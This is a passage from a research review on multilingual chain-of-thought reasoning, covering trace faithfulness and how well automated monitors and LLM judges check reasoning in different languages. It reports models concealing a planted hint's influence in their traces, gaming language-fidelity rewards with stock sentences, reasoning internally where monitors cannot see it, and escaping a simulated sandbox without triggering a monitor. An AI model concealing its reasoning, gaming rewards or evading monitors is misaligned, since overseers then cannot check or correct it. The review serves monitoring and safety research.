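A stricter measure, which counts only responses that are both correct and at least 90% French, shows the problem. On French competition problems, the 4-billion-parameter version answered 36.5% correctly, and 80.4% of its lines counted as French, but only 10.1% of its responses met the stricter measure. The gradual method had similar accuracy, at 36.0%, and 35.1% of its responses met the measure.

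The whole-response detector worked fairly well without the second reward, so the gaming seems to happen only when something else favors English or Chinese. The team that reported these results was comparing a rival method with its own. The team's line-by-line check also has a weakness, since a model could put its English into a few very long lines.

Jinnai's measure is even coarser, counting a trace as Japanese if it contains a single character of hiragana, one of the Japanese scripts. CAT-Thinking scored 100%, but 84.8% of its traces opened with a Japanese sentence asking whether it was permitted to solve the problem, which alone would pass the test. Jinnai thinks the model learned to write this sentence as an easy way to reach the minimum trace length that the reward required. The measure would miss a switch to English after that sentence, though the published examples do continue in Japanese.

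### What happens to instruction following

Mofakhami and colleagues tested instruction following after training, using *Marco-Bench-MIF*, the multilingual version of IFEval. The table compares Tiny Aya L2-Thinker with its counterpart that reasons in English and with other models.

| Model | Score, English prompts | Score, other prompts | Traces in the prompt's language, other prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
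| Tiny Aya, English traces | 71.2% | 52.8% | 7.9% |
| Tiny Aya L2-Thinker | 72.7% | 50.7% | 96.8% |
| M-Thinker-7B | 57.1% | 28.2% | 94.1% |
| Magistral-Small-24B | 78.9% | 50.9% | 48.9% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 37.0% | 23.8% | 31.4% |
| Qwen3.5-4B with a prefill | 34.6% | 33.8% | 82.3% |

Tiny Aya scored 2.1 points lower on non-English prompts when it reasoned in the user's language. The two models differed by 1.5 points even on English prompts, where both reasoned in English, so the 2.1-point gap could come from chance differences in training. Both scored about 20 points lower on non-English prompts than on English ones, so the language of the prompt and answer mattered far more than the language of the reasoning. But on advanced mathematics, reasoning in the user's language reduced accuracy from 18.6% to 11.1%. This fits the idea that most format rules require less reasoning than hard problems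 do.

The training mix may have protected compliance because it included about 4.9 million ordinary instruction examples without reasoning, in 67 languages. The result also depends on telling the model to think in the prompt's language, because it may otherwise revert to English. An average over many languages could hide larger losses in a few, although both twins' scores varied across languages by about the same amount.

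M-Thinker-7B did much worse, scoring about half as high on non-English prompts as on English ones. Mofakhami and colleagues blame reinforcement learning that focused on mathematics in five languages. That is plausible, but they report no score from before that training, so the size of the loss is unknown.

Qwen3.5-4B scored 10 points higher after a prefill in the user's language, whereas a penalty for reasoning in that language would have lowered its score. However, many of its prefilled traces repeated themselves until they reached the token limit, so its scores probably reflect unfinished answers as well as broken constraints. The comparison run also had no English prefill, so the forced opening itself could have caused the improvement.

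In *x1*, Ye, Feng and colleagues (2026) also tested whether models follow an instruction to answer in the language of the question. They had Qwen3 models translate their own reasoning traces into 30 languages, trained the models on the translations, and then taught them to choose a reasoning language for each question. On Swahili questions, the 14-billion-parameter version always reasoned in the specified language but answered in Swahili only 54.4% of the time, up from 49.6% before training. On Bengali questions, the share of answers in Bengali fell from 97.6% to 70.8%. The 4-billion-parameter version showed no such drop in Bengali, so the training doesn't always cause this loss.

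## Does the written reasoning determine the answer equally in every language?

In the models that researchers have tested, the written reasoning does not determine the answer equally in every language. On grade-school mathematics, answers usually depend heavily on the reasoning, and in some larger models they depend on it less in English than in other languages. But the differences don't correspond to how much text is available in each language, and two tests can give opposite results for the same model.

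Faithfulness is the degree to which the written reasoning reflects what determined the answer. It matters here because people read traces to find out why a model broke a rule. Suppose a prompt forbids commas, the trace includes "I must avoid commas", and the answer is full of them. If the trace shapes the answer, the model considered the rule and failed to follow it, but if the trace has little influence, that sentence doesn't explain the commas. Earlier sections gave reasons to doubt that traces are faithful, since harmful answers sometimes follow safe traces and moral verdicts can differ after similar reasoning.

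### Three tests of faithfulness

Take a problem about five boxes of 12 eggs, with a trace that ends "5 × 12 = 60, so the answer is 60."

Truncation removes part of the trace, such as that last sentence, and makes the model answer immediately. If it still answers 60, the answer didn't depend on that sentence. Error injection changes the final number in the trace to 70. The model has copied its trace if it then answers 70, and has relied on something else if it still answers 60. A planted hint is a misleading remark added to the prompt, such as "a professor thinks the answer is 48". If the model switches to 48 and its trace presents this as its own calculation, the trace omits the hint that determined the answer.

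Truncation and error injection test whether the answer depends on the trace, while a planted hint tests whether the trace reveals an outside influence. A model can do well on one measure and badly on the other. Ignoring an injected error isn't necessarily a fault, since a careful model should reject a step such as 5 × 12 = 70.

### Some larger models copy fewer errors in English

In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) truncated models' reasoning traces and inserted errors into them, using 250 grade-school problems in 11 languages. They used a prefill to make each model reason in the language of the problem, so the prompt language and the reasoning language changed together. The table gives the percentage of answers that repeated a wrong number the researchers had put in the last sentence of the trace. "R1" marks models that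 DeepSeek trained on R1's outputs.

| Model | English | German | Chinese | Swahili | Telugu |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Qwen-7B | 56% | 57% | 71% | 53% | 51% |
| R1-Qwen-14B | 26% | 50% | 54% | 59% | 28% |
| R1-Qwen-32B | 12% | 43% | 59% | 60% | 40% |
| R1-Llama-8B | 52% | 48% | 63% | 33% | 38% |
| R1-Llama-70B | 24% | 26% | 7% | 53% | 49% |
| Qwen3-14B | 7% | 6% | 3% | 10% | 6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 2% | 7% | 2% | 4% | 20% |

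Zhao and colleagues conclude that models rely on their reasoning traces more in languages other than English. R1-Qwen-32B fits this pattern. It copied the error from its trace into 12% of its English answers, compared with 40% to 61% in each of the other ten languages. The smaller models don't fit the pattern. R1-Llama-8B, for example, copied errors more often in English than in six other languages. R1-Llama-70B fits the pattern except in Chinese.

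Lower-resource languages do not stand out as a group. R1-Qwen-32B copied errors about as often in Chinese as in Swahili, and less often in Telugu than in either.

The two Qwen3 models rarely copied the wrong number, but they don't seem to have ignored their traces, because truncation hurt their accuracy badly. Qwen3-14B's accuracy in English fell from 95% to about 20% without the last third of the trace, and to about 41% without the first third, even though the conclusion was still there. Zhao and colleagues suspect that these models had memorized the answers during training, but a memorized answer should survive truncation too. The models may instead have used the earlier steps in the trace to notice and correct the altered sentence.

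### Cutting the trace short

Truncating the reasoning trace can lower accuracy in other languages as well as in English. When the last third of its trace was removed, R1-Qwen-32B's accuracy fell by 27% of its original value in English, 16% in Chinese, 35% in German and 43% in Swahili. Removing the first or middle third made little difference in most languages for the models trained on R1's outputs.

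Drops in percentage points can mislead when accuracy is already low. R1-Qwen-7B lost only 3 points in Swahili without the last third of its reasoning, but its accuracy had started at 5%.

In Telugu, some models did better with part of the trace missing. R1-Llama-70B's accuracy rose from 47% to about 79% without the first third of its trace. This is probably because the test makes the model answer immediately, not because the missing text was harmful. Telugu traces use up the 8,192-token limit quickly, so some would otherwise never reach an answer. R1-Qwen-14B's results support this explanation. It solved 28% of Telugu problems normally, but 38% when it received its own complete trace and had to answer immediately. The gains in Telugu are therefore poor evidence about faithfulness.

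### Swapping traces between languages

Zhao and colleagues also gave models a problem in one language together with a reasoning trace from the same problem in another language. The table shows R1-Qwen-14B's accuracy after these swaps. Where the two languages match, the model received its own trace back.

| Trace from the | English problem | Chinese problem | Swahili problem | Telugu problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
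| English run | 86% | 86% | 85% | 85% |
| Chinese run | 87% | 87% | 87% | 87% |
| Swahili run | 33% | 34% | 26% | 28% |
| Telugu run | 41% | 40% | 37% | 38% |

Accuracy depends almost entirely on which language the trace came from. With a Chinese trace, the model solved Swahili problems as often as English ones, but with a Swahili trace it failed most English problems it could otherwise solve. A similar swap of traces barely changed refusals. A mathematics trace usually states the answer, so the model only has to copy it, whereas the decision to refuse is often made before the trace begins.

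The swap doesn't show that the difficulty lies entirely in reasoning in Swahili. The Swahili trace also contains any misunderstandings from when the model read the Swahili problem, and the swap carries them into the English problem.

The prompt language still had some effect, but not in the expected direction. With the same Chinese traces, the model answered 87% of Telugu problems correctly and 74% of German and French ones.

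Zhao and colleagues machine-translated the traces into English before swapping them, to test whether models simply make better use of English text. They report that this usually raised accuracy for Swahili and Telugu traces, but their figures for R1-Qwen-14B support this only for Swahili, and only weakly. Across the 11 problem languages, translating Swahili traces raised accuracy by 0 to 3 points, with an average of 1.6. Translating Telugu traces lowered accuracy in ten of the 11 languages, by 3.2 points on average. Translation errors may have hidden a small benefit from English. But translation should have helped far more if the Swahili and Telugu traces had contained good reasoning that the model couldn't use in those languages, so the main problem was probably the content of the traces.

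### Answers that form before the trace ends

A model that can work out the answer internally has less need of its trace. In the truncation experiment from the first section, Liu and colleagues cut each trace at regular points and also checked whether the visible text already contained the correct number. Their latent reasoning score counts answers that were correct before the trace contained them:

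$$\text{LRS}=\int_0^1 a(r)\,\big(1-g(r)\big)\,dr$$

Here r is the fraction of the trace that the model sees, a is its accuracy at that point, and g is the share of its correct answers that the visible text already contains. The integral averages over all points where the trace is cut.

For R1-Qwen-32B on grade-school problems, the score is 0.53 in English and 0.30 in both Swahili and Telugu. Liu and colleagues conclude that the model relies more on written reasoning in lower-resource languages. But the score can't exceed the model's average accuracy, which is also much lower in those languages. Dividing the score by the average accuracy gives the share of correct answers that the model reached before they appeared in the trace.

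| R1-Qwen-32B | English | Chinese | Swahili | Telugu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy over all cuts | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.38 | 0.39 |
| Latent reasoning score | 0.53 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Score divided by accuracy | 71% | 64% | 79% | 77% |

By this measure, correct answers in Swahili and Telugu were at least as likely to come early as those in English. Scores were lower in those languages mostly because the model could solve fewer problems. The model may still need the opening steps more in Swahili, because it succeeded much less often there without any trace.

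Some early answers were probably memorized. Liu and colleagues took problems that a model had solved without a reasoning trace and changed one number in each, which usually changed the correct answer. Again without a trace, R1-Qwen-32B still gave the old answer to 32% of the English problems and 37% of the Swahili ones. The 7B model did so for 31% and 52%, so its early Swahili answers are especially doubtful evidence of internal reasoning. All these figures are slightly too high because about 10% of the edited problems kept the same correct answer.

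The pattern also depends on training. Nemotron-32B, which NVIDIA trained from the same base model with reinforcement learning, often wrote the correct answer within the first fifth of its steps and then kept writing. Its latent reasoning score was 0.11 in English and 0.18 in Swahili. A test that removed only the later part of such a trace could make the whole trace look irrelevant, even though its opening had produced the answer.

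### Misleading hints in 13 languages

In *The Fragility of Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Across Typologically Diverse Languages*, Onyame, Zhou and colleagues planted misleading hints in multiple-choice questions and tested 16 models in 13 languages. The reasoning traces were unfaithful 95.9% of the time on average, and the problem was worst in lower-resource languages.

The simple hint pointed directly to a wrong answer, C. The complex hint told the model to number the options from A = 0 to D = 3, calculate (K + Q) mod 4, and turn the result back into a letter. ("Mod 4" means the remainder after dividing by 4.) Onyame and colleagues then looked only at the cases where the model chose C. If f is the number of those cases, and c is the number in which the trace hid, distorted or rationalized the hint's influence, the rate is

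$$U=\frac{c}{f}$$

The mean rate of unfaithful traces is 95.9%, so even if every trace in a lower-resource language were unfaithful, that language would be only 4.1 points above the mean. Onyame and colleagues describe most combinations of model and language as close to the maximum, so the test mainly shows that traces fail it across models and languages. That is a serious result if the test is sound, but it is weak evidence that changing the language causes the failure.

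The rate also doesn't show how often models followed the hint. Suppose a model chooses the hinted answer on 40 of 100 English questions and hides the hint's influence in 38 of them. In Swahili, it chooses the hinted answer 10 times and hides the influence every time. The rate is 95% in English and 100% in Swahili, even though English has almost four times as many hidden cases.

Some of the Swahili cases might not involve the hint. A model that can't solve a question will sometimes pick C by chance, and then there is no influence to report in its trace. This should happen more often in languages where the model is weaker. Onyame and colleagues found that in lower-resource languages, complex hints led to fewer switches to C and more to B and D, which looks more like confusion than an attempt to hide the hint's influence.

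### Following a hint isn't always deception

Onyame and colleagues call their measure a deception rate, but some of the traces they count are quite open. In one example, Qwen3-32B correctly works out that the answer to a chemistry question is A. It then writes that it should apply the instruction about K and Q, notes that the prompt doesn't define them, and decides that both equal 1. This gives 2, which means C. The reasoning is poor, but the trace shows why the answer changed. The hint was also worded as a way to find the correct answer, so the model may have treated it as an instruction.

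Onyame and colleagues argue that Qwen3 chose the values to reach C. That's possible, but a model that picked K and Q arbitrarily would also land on C about a quarter of the time, and only those runs count towards the rate. The hint does have one natural reading, which is to continue the numbering through the alphabet. That gives K = 10 and Q = 16, and 26 mod 4 is 2, or C. Claude Haiku 4.5's trace set out four readings, starting with this one, and the model kept the two that gave C.

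Invented procedures of this kind make up 67% of the failures. If that figure covers every failure, at most about 32% of the hinted answers came with a trace that never mentioned the hint:

$$0.959\times(1-0.67)\approx 0.32$$

That is still a lot, and some of these cases are worse than anything in the Qwen3 example. GPT-OSS-120B calculated a ratio of 0.32, matched it to option A, dismissed the hint as a "nonsense hidden instruction" and settled on A. Its final answer repeated 0.32 but gave the letter C, and nothing in the trace would have warned a reader of the change.

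### When does a model commit to the hint?

According to Onyame and colleagues, models often commit to the hinted answer within the first 15% of the text they generate. The researchers used the logit lens to track how strongly a model's internal activity favoured each of the four answer letters as it wrote. After a simple hint, C often became dominant almost immediately in GPT-OSS-120B.

A model can favor an answer early without having decided on it, because a prompt that has just named C tends to make that letter more probable whatever the model eventually answers. In runs where GPT-OSS-120B ended on the correct answer, A and C could still compete. With complex hints, A sometimes led before C overtook it, so the model didn't always commit early. Truncating the reasoning could help show whether an early preference is a decision. It probably is if the model already answers C when forced to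 stop after 15% of the text and later text rarely changes that answer.

### Harder hints are harder to hide

Dhoot, Hao and Roe (2026), in *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation*, reached a more optimistic conclusion with a similar test, though they didn't compare languages. They tested 11 models, including Qwen3-32B and GPT-OSS-120B, and kept only questions that each model could answer correctly in at least half of four attempts. They also measured how often a model chose the hinted option with no hint present. With n questions and c cases of concealed following, their measure is

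$$\Delta=\frac{c}{n}-b$$

where b is that baseline rate. A case counts as concealed only if the trace doesn't acknowledge the hint. Accidental choices of the hinted option therefore largely cancel out, and openly working through a hint doesn't count as concealment.

With simple hints, concealed hint-following exceeded the baseline by 3 points for GPT-OSS-120B and by 38 for GPT-5.5. With hints that required a calculation, it fell close to the baseline for most models. Qwen3-32B and GPT-5.5 were each 5 points above the baseline, and Qwen3.5-122B, which received a different kind of hint, was 17 points above. Removing the filter on questions roughly doubled how often Gemini 2.5 Flash followed complex hints, which fits the suspicion that weak performance inflates apparent hint-following in lower-resource languages.

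Dhoot and colleagues tested whether models reveal their use of a hint because they must write down calculations they can't do internally. They define necessity as a model's accuracy at decoding the hint with a trace minus its accuracy without one. Necessity varied greatly between models. For example, most could solve small logic puzzles without a trace, but GPT-OSS-120B usually couldn't. Necessity doesn't fully explain why models reveal the hint, however, because they mostly mentioned it even when they could have decoded it without a trace. They had no instruction or incentive to hide it, but training against a monitor could create such an incentive.

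A model may also need written reasoning more in some languages than in others. If it can decode a hint internally in English but has to write out the steps in Swahili, its Swahili trace could be better evidence of what determined the answer. Repeating the experiment with English prompts and prefilled traces in both languages would test this, provided the model could decode the hints in either language.

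## Can people and automated monitors check reasoning in other languages?

People and automated monitors can check reasoning in other languages, but probably less reliably than in English, and nobody seems to know how much less. Most of the evidence comes from models that judge answers rather than reasoning traces. These models often judge the same content differently depending on its language, though they don't always do worst in lower-resource languages.

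The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as the degree to which people can tell what an AI system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence. A reasoning trace is one kind of evidence. Traces often leave out what determined the answer, as the previous section described, but even a faithful trace doesn't help a reader who can't understand it.

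### English suits the developer, but not always the user

Suppose someone asks in Swahili for help with a tax form, and the model ignores half of the instructions. The user might want to read the trace to find out why, but may not be able to if it is in English. The developer needs to find the few cases of serious misbehaviour among a huge number of conversations in many languages. One monitor and one team of reviewers can cover all of them if every trace is in English, but if traces follow the user's language, the developer needs a monitor that works in each language and native speakers to check it.

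In practice, developers favour English. Most models reason in it by default, and when the user writes in a lower-resource language, they usually solve more problems by reasoning in English than in the user's language. A developer who switches a model's reasoning to Swahili may therefore get less accurate answers as well as reasoning that is harder to check.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, suggests that legibility can be worth some loss of capability. For example, a developer might reject a change that makes a model slightly more capable but its trace much harder to read. When the choice is between languages, the tradeoff depends on who reads the trace. Having the model reason in Swahili instead of English would reduce its capability but make the trace easier to read for a Swahili speaker who knows no English, while an English-speaking reviewer would find the trace harder to read.

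The conflict is smaller when users see only a summary of the reasoning. A provider could keep the English trace for its monitors and write the summary in the user's language. However, the user could not check the summary against the original trace.

### A legibility score of zero

*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) presents a metric developed at Google DeepMind. A language model grades each reasoning trace from 0 to 4 on legibility, which is whether a person can follow the reasoning, and on coverage, which is whether the trace contains all the steps needed to reach the answer. A trace in a different language from the prompt scores 0 for legibility, and a mixture of languages scores about 2.

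One of the paper's examples is an English question about the hypotenuse of a right triangle with legs of 3 and 4. A trace that correctly explains the solution in German scores 0 for legibility and 4 for coverage. A German speaker could follow every step, but the metric is based on the assumption that the person checking the trace also wrote the prompt and has no translation software.

Emmons and colleagues also argue that a monitor should flag an unexpected change of language as an anomaly. They admit that this rule may be wrong for translation tasks, or when a model reasons mainly in a language other than the user's. A later version could accept any high-resource language, but for now they prefer a strict baseline.

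The dominant-language exception covers most cases in which a model receives a prompt in a lower-resource language. Emmons and colleagues tested five models on hard problems in mathematics, science and abstract reasoning, and average legibility ranged from 97.3% of the maximum for Qwen3-235B to 99.9% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The grader found no foreign languages apart from DeepSeek-R1's occasional switches to Chinese. But these tests are normally given in English. Skorobogat and colleagues found that the thinking version of Qwen3-235B reasoned mostly in English when given translated competition problems, so most of those reasoning traces would score 0 even if they were clearly written.

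The score therefore combines whether the trace is clear with whether it is in the user's language, which a developer would want to know separately. It also measures only what a person can read unaided. Emmons and colleagues leave open whether an automated monitor could understand a trace that the user can't.

They advise against using the score as a training target, because a model could learn to raise it without becoming easier to monitor. Models have already learned to exploit similar rewards for reasoning in a particular language.

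### The same answer, different verdicts

An automated monitor is usually a language model that judges text, so research on models as judges is relevant. In *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Fu and Liu (2025) gave five models the same questions and answers to judge in up to 25 languages. The tasks included reading comprehension, grade-school mathematics and summarization. Every answer was the dataset's reference answer, so a perfect judge would have accepted all of them in every language.

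Fu and Liu measured consistency with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement that chance would produce:

$$\kappa=\frac{P-P_e}{1-P_e},\qquad P_e=p^2+(1-p)^2$$

Here P is how often the judge gives the same verdict in two languages, and p is the overall share of answers it accepts. The expression for chance agreement applies to yes-or-no verdicts. Fu and Liu report an average kappa of about 0.3, but their detailed results average about 0.24 for yes-or-no verdicts and about 0.17 for grades from 1 to 5.

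For some judges, these figures make agreement look worse than it is. When a judge accepts nearly everything, chance agreement is very high, so a few stray rejections are enough to produce a low kappa. Solving the formula for P gives the actual rate of agreement.

| Judge and task | Answers accepted | Kappa | Agreement between two languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aya Expanse 32B, reading comprehension | 96.9% | 0.30 | 96% |
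| GPT-4o, mathematics | 85.0% | 0.24 | 80% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, mathematics | 64.3% | 0.10 | 59% |

Aya's verdicts hardly depend on the language, despite a kappa of only 0.30, but Llama's results are poor, since chance alone would produce 54% agreement. Consistency was generally lowest in lower-resource languages. Llama's verdicts on mathematics had a kappa of 0.002 between Telugu and English, so its verdict in one language was almost useless for predicting its verdict in the other.

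Neither a larger model nor one trained specifically for many languages reliably helped. Asking GPT-4o for an explanation along with the grade raised its kappa on reading comprehension from 0.25 to 0.32. On mathematics, a majority vote of three open-weight models (0.22) was more consistent than the worst of the three (0.10) but less consistent than the best (0.26).

All five judges are now old, and current models may do much better. The test also used only correct answers, so it measures how often a judge wrongly rejects good text in each language but not how often it misses bad text, which is the more dangerous error in a monitor.

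### Developers often check judges in the wrong languages

Researchers can test whether a model works as a judge in a language by comparing its verdicts with those of people who speak it. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings* (Doğruöz et al., 2026) reviewed 33 papers that used models as judges in multilingual or low-resource settings. Of these, 23 compared the judge with human or other reference labels in at least one language, two tested only whether the judge was consistent, and eight reported no check.

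Validation is therefore fairly common, but often absent where it would be most useful. One team built a judge for dialogue in English, French, German, Italian and Chinese, but compared it with human ratings only in English. Three of the eight papers without any check judged text in lower-resource languages. One used GPT-4o as the only judge of Nepali text, and another scored answers in Yoruba. The third covered 18 languages, including Telugu and Swahili, and treated the judge's preferences as correct.

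The studies that did check lower-resource languages give reason for concern. According to the review, one found that models and people agreed less when they scored answers directly, particularly in Bengali and Odia. Another found that GPT-4 tended to score answers higher than people did when the human raters disagreed, especially in lower-resource languages and those without a Latin script. A monitor with the same bias would be too lenient in these languages, where its developer is least likely to notice.

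The review covers papers from one archive of language research, up to November 2025. It doesn't show how carefully AI companies validate their internal monitors.

### Human and automated verdicts in ten languages

*Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes how government institutes from Singapore, Japan, Kenya and several other countries jointly tested two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B, in ten languages. The institutes translated over 6,000 prompts covering privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaks, which are attempts to get around a model's safety rules. To compare an automated judge with people, they had a third model judge whether each answer was acceptable, then had human annotators judge the same answers.

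| Language | Verdicts on which the judge and humans differed |
|---|---|
| English, Cantonese, Malay, Kiswahili | 5% or less |
| Korean | 6.7% |
| French | 8.3% |
| Farsi | 8.9% |
| Mandarin Chinese | 10.6% |
| Telugu | 15.0% |
| Japanese | 18.9% |

The amount of training text doesn't explain this order. Japanese has far more text on the web than Swahili, yet the judge disagreed with people much more often in Japanese.

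However, the languages weren't all tested on the same prompts. Jailbreak prompts caused the most disagreement in every non-English language where the institutes used them. The Cantonese set contained only prompts about privacy and intellectual property, so Cantonese might have ranked much higher with the full set. Each language also had few annotators, who may have applied different standards, and the results come from a single run.

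There can also be systematic errors even when the rate of disagreement is low. The Canadian team that reviewed the Cantonese answers found that the judge accepted text encouraging a harmful idea as long as it contained no detailed steps, and that it did not account for the regional context.

The most common cause of disagreement between the judge and the human annotator was an answer that opened with a warning and then helped. In one example, a user has a lock of hair belonging to a named man and asks whether it can be used for a DNA test. The model mentions legal and ethical considerations but explains what the test requires. The judge accepted the answer because of the warning, while the annotator rejected it because the detail seemed to endorse the test.

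A judge could easily make the same mistake with reasoning traces, since a model may write that an action is forbidden, consider it, and then plan it anyway. But the exercise covered only answers. A judge could do worse on traces because they are usually longer and less tidy, or better because they may include an intention that the model hides in its answer.

### Monitoring works fairly well, but is getting harder

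OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (December 2025) introduced 13 evaluations across 24 test environments. Some change the model's situation, for instance by adding a hint, and test whether a monitor can tell from the reasoning trace that the change affected the answer. Others test whether the monitor can identify the steps a model took to solve a problem, or predict from the trace that the model will cheat.

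In almost every setting, monitors that read the traces did much better than those that saw only actions and final outputs. Models were generally easier to monitor when they reasoned longer. It also helped to ask a model a follow-up question, such as whether it had done something "sketchy", and read the new trace.

OpenAI also found that a smaller model, given more time to reason, could come close to a larger one in capability while being easier to monitor. It calls the extra compute this takes a monitorability tax. Having a model reason in a language its reviewers can read would be a similar trade, giving up some accuracy to make the reasoning easier to check.

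Monitors also raise false alarms. In *Investigating CoT Monitorability in Large Reasoning Models*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2025) added misleading cues to multiple-choice questions and had Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite monitor the responses. For Qwen3-14B, they reported that the model followed the cue and the monitor missed it in 2.3% of all cases, while the model resisted the cue and the monitor flagged the response anyway in 54.7%. A monitor this sensitive would seem to detect misbehaviour well in almost any language, simply because it flags most responses.

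A year after OpenAI's evaluation, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening. In the paper behind that report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some are weakening faster than they had expected.

*AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), from the Chinese news outlet 凤凰网科技 (ifeng Tech), reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved, without writing out any working, mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The previous best was about six minutes. Recent models are also better at leaving specified content out of their traces when told to, although they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words.

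In another test, AISI told models to escape from a simulated sandbox, an environment that restricts what they can do. In the weakest sandbox, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without setting off the monitor in 45% of the attempts it carried out, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. Mythos refused in 64% of runs, so undetected escapes made up at most 16% of all runs (0.36 × 0.45). The monitor had access only to the model's actions, so the result doesn't show what reading the trace would have revealed, in any language.

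OpenAI expects the trend to continue. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) found that better pretraining makes a model better at reasoning without a trace, and that reinforcement learning can give it more control over what the trace contains. AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially when misbehaviour is hard to hide or takes a lot of reasoning to carry out.

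### The missing detection rates

There may not yet be a direct comparison of detection rates for the same misbehaviour written in different languages. Neither OpenAI's summary of its evaluations nor Yang and colleagues' main results are broken down by trace language. Onyame and colleagues covered 13 languages, but they tested whether traces disclose a hint, not whether a monitor recognizes the same disclosure in each language.

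Such a test would start with traces that contain known misbehaviour and similar ones that don't. Bilingual experts would produce versions in each language with the same steps and the same degree of openness, and one monitor would read them all. The experimenters would report two numbers for each language: the detection rate D, which is the share of misbehaving traces that the monitor flags, and the false alarm rate F, which is the share of harmless ones it flags. The G-mean² score, which OpenAI uses in its charts, normally combines them as

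$$G^2=D\,(1-F)$$

A monitor that flags everything has a perfect detection rate but scores zero.

Small differences in these rates can matter a lot because serious misbehaviour is rare. Suppose 10 in every 10,000 traces contain it. A monitor that detects 90% of these cases in English, with a 1% false alarm rate, would catch nine and raise about 100 false alarms. If its rates in Telugu were 70% and 5%, it would catch seven and raise about 500. A reviewer would find one real case in every 12 English flags but only one in every 72 Telugu flags, and might soon stop taking Telugu flags seriously.

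About 200 traces containing misbehavior per language would usually be enough for the test to detect a fall from 90% to 80%, by the same calculation as for the missing IFEval experiment. Translating the same traces into each language should reduce that number.

Testing the monitor on translated traces would isolate its reading ability, but translations may be clearer than what a model writes when it reasons in Telugu. A second version of the test should therefore use traces that models wrote in each language. Comparing the two results would show whether the monitor misses cases because it reads Telugu poorly or because the model writes it poorly.

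### Translating the trace first

A developer could instead translate every trace into English and use a single English monitor. This is attractive if translation software handles a language better than the monitor does. It would also help human reviewers, who can't learn every language the model's users speak.

Translation can make confused text look more coherent than it is. In the joint testing exercise, a Telugu prompt asked whether a man in Yokohama was someone's biological parent. The annotators called the Telugu answer incomprehensible, but their estimated English translation includes fluent sentences about the man's career as a film star. A monitor that read only the English would find a wrong but mostly readable answer and miss how incoherent the original was.

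Machine translation can also mix up languages. The Canadian team found that translations into Cantonese often drifted into Mandarin and needed extensive correction. Such errors may be less common in translations into English, but if a translation drops even one "not", a reader could mistake a refusal for a plan to act.

Translating a model's reasoning can erase evidence of whether the model followed its instructions. Suppose a prompt requires the word "mother" and forbids "mom". Jayakumar and colleagues found that translation software can fail to distinguish these words, which would leave a reviewer unable to tell whether the model had confused them. Translation also changes word counts, spelling and punctuation, and it can hide that the trace switched languages halfway through.

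A language model asked to translate a harmful plan could also soften it, refuse to translate it, or follow an instruction in the trace. It could also add its own instructions to the text, as the translating model sometimes did in Gurgurov and colleagues' study.

Giving the monitor both the original and the translation would avoid some of these problems. The monitor could use the English to follow the argument and the original to check exact words, although it would have to read at least twice as much text. The missing experiment could also test whether this works better than either version alone.

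### What developers can do now

Developers should record the languages of the prompt, reasoning and answer separately for every response. Running a language detector on each line of the trace takes little compute and shows where the language switches, which a single label for the whole trace would not show.

Developers should also measure the monitor's detection and false alarm rates in every language the model reasons in, using cases labelled by native speakers. Doğruöz and colleagues recommend human evaluation of at least a small subset, with statistical confidence estimates. An overall error rate isn't enough, because good performance on many English traces can hide a complete failure in Telugu. Developers should repeat the measurements when they replace the monitor, since Yang and colleagues found that GPT-4o mini flagged far too much and GPT-5 nano too little.

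Yes-or-no questions are a sensible default for the monitor, because Fu and Liu generally found them more consistent across languages than grades. The monitor should also quote the passage behind its verdict in the original language, so that a native speaker can check a few lines instead of the whole trace. Yang and colleagues' monitor similarly reports the type of misbehaviour, its severity and the supporting evidence.

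Monitors should flag a switch of language when it is unusual for that model, given the prompt language and type of task. For example, if a model that always reasons in English about Swahili prompts writes three paragraphs in Russian, a person who reads Russian should look at them. Flagging every English trace that follows a Swahili prompt would be useless, because it would produce an alarm for almost every Swahili user. Flagging every switch would be equally useless for a model such as QwQ-32B-Preview, which mixes languages in most of its responses to Chinese problems.
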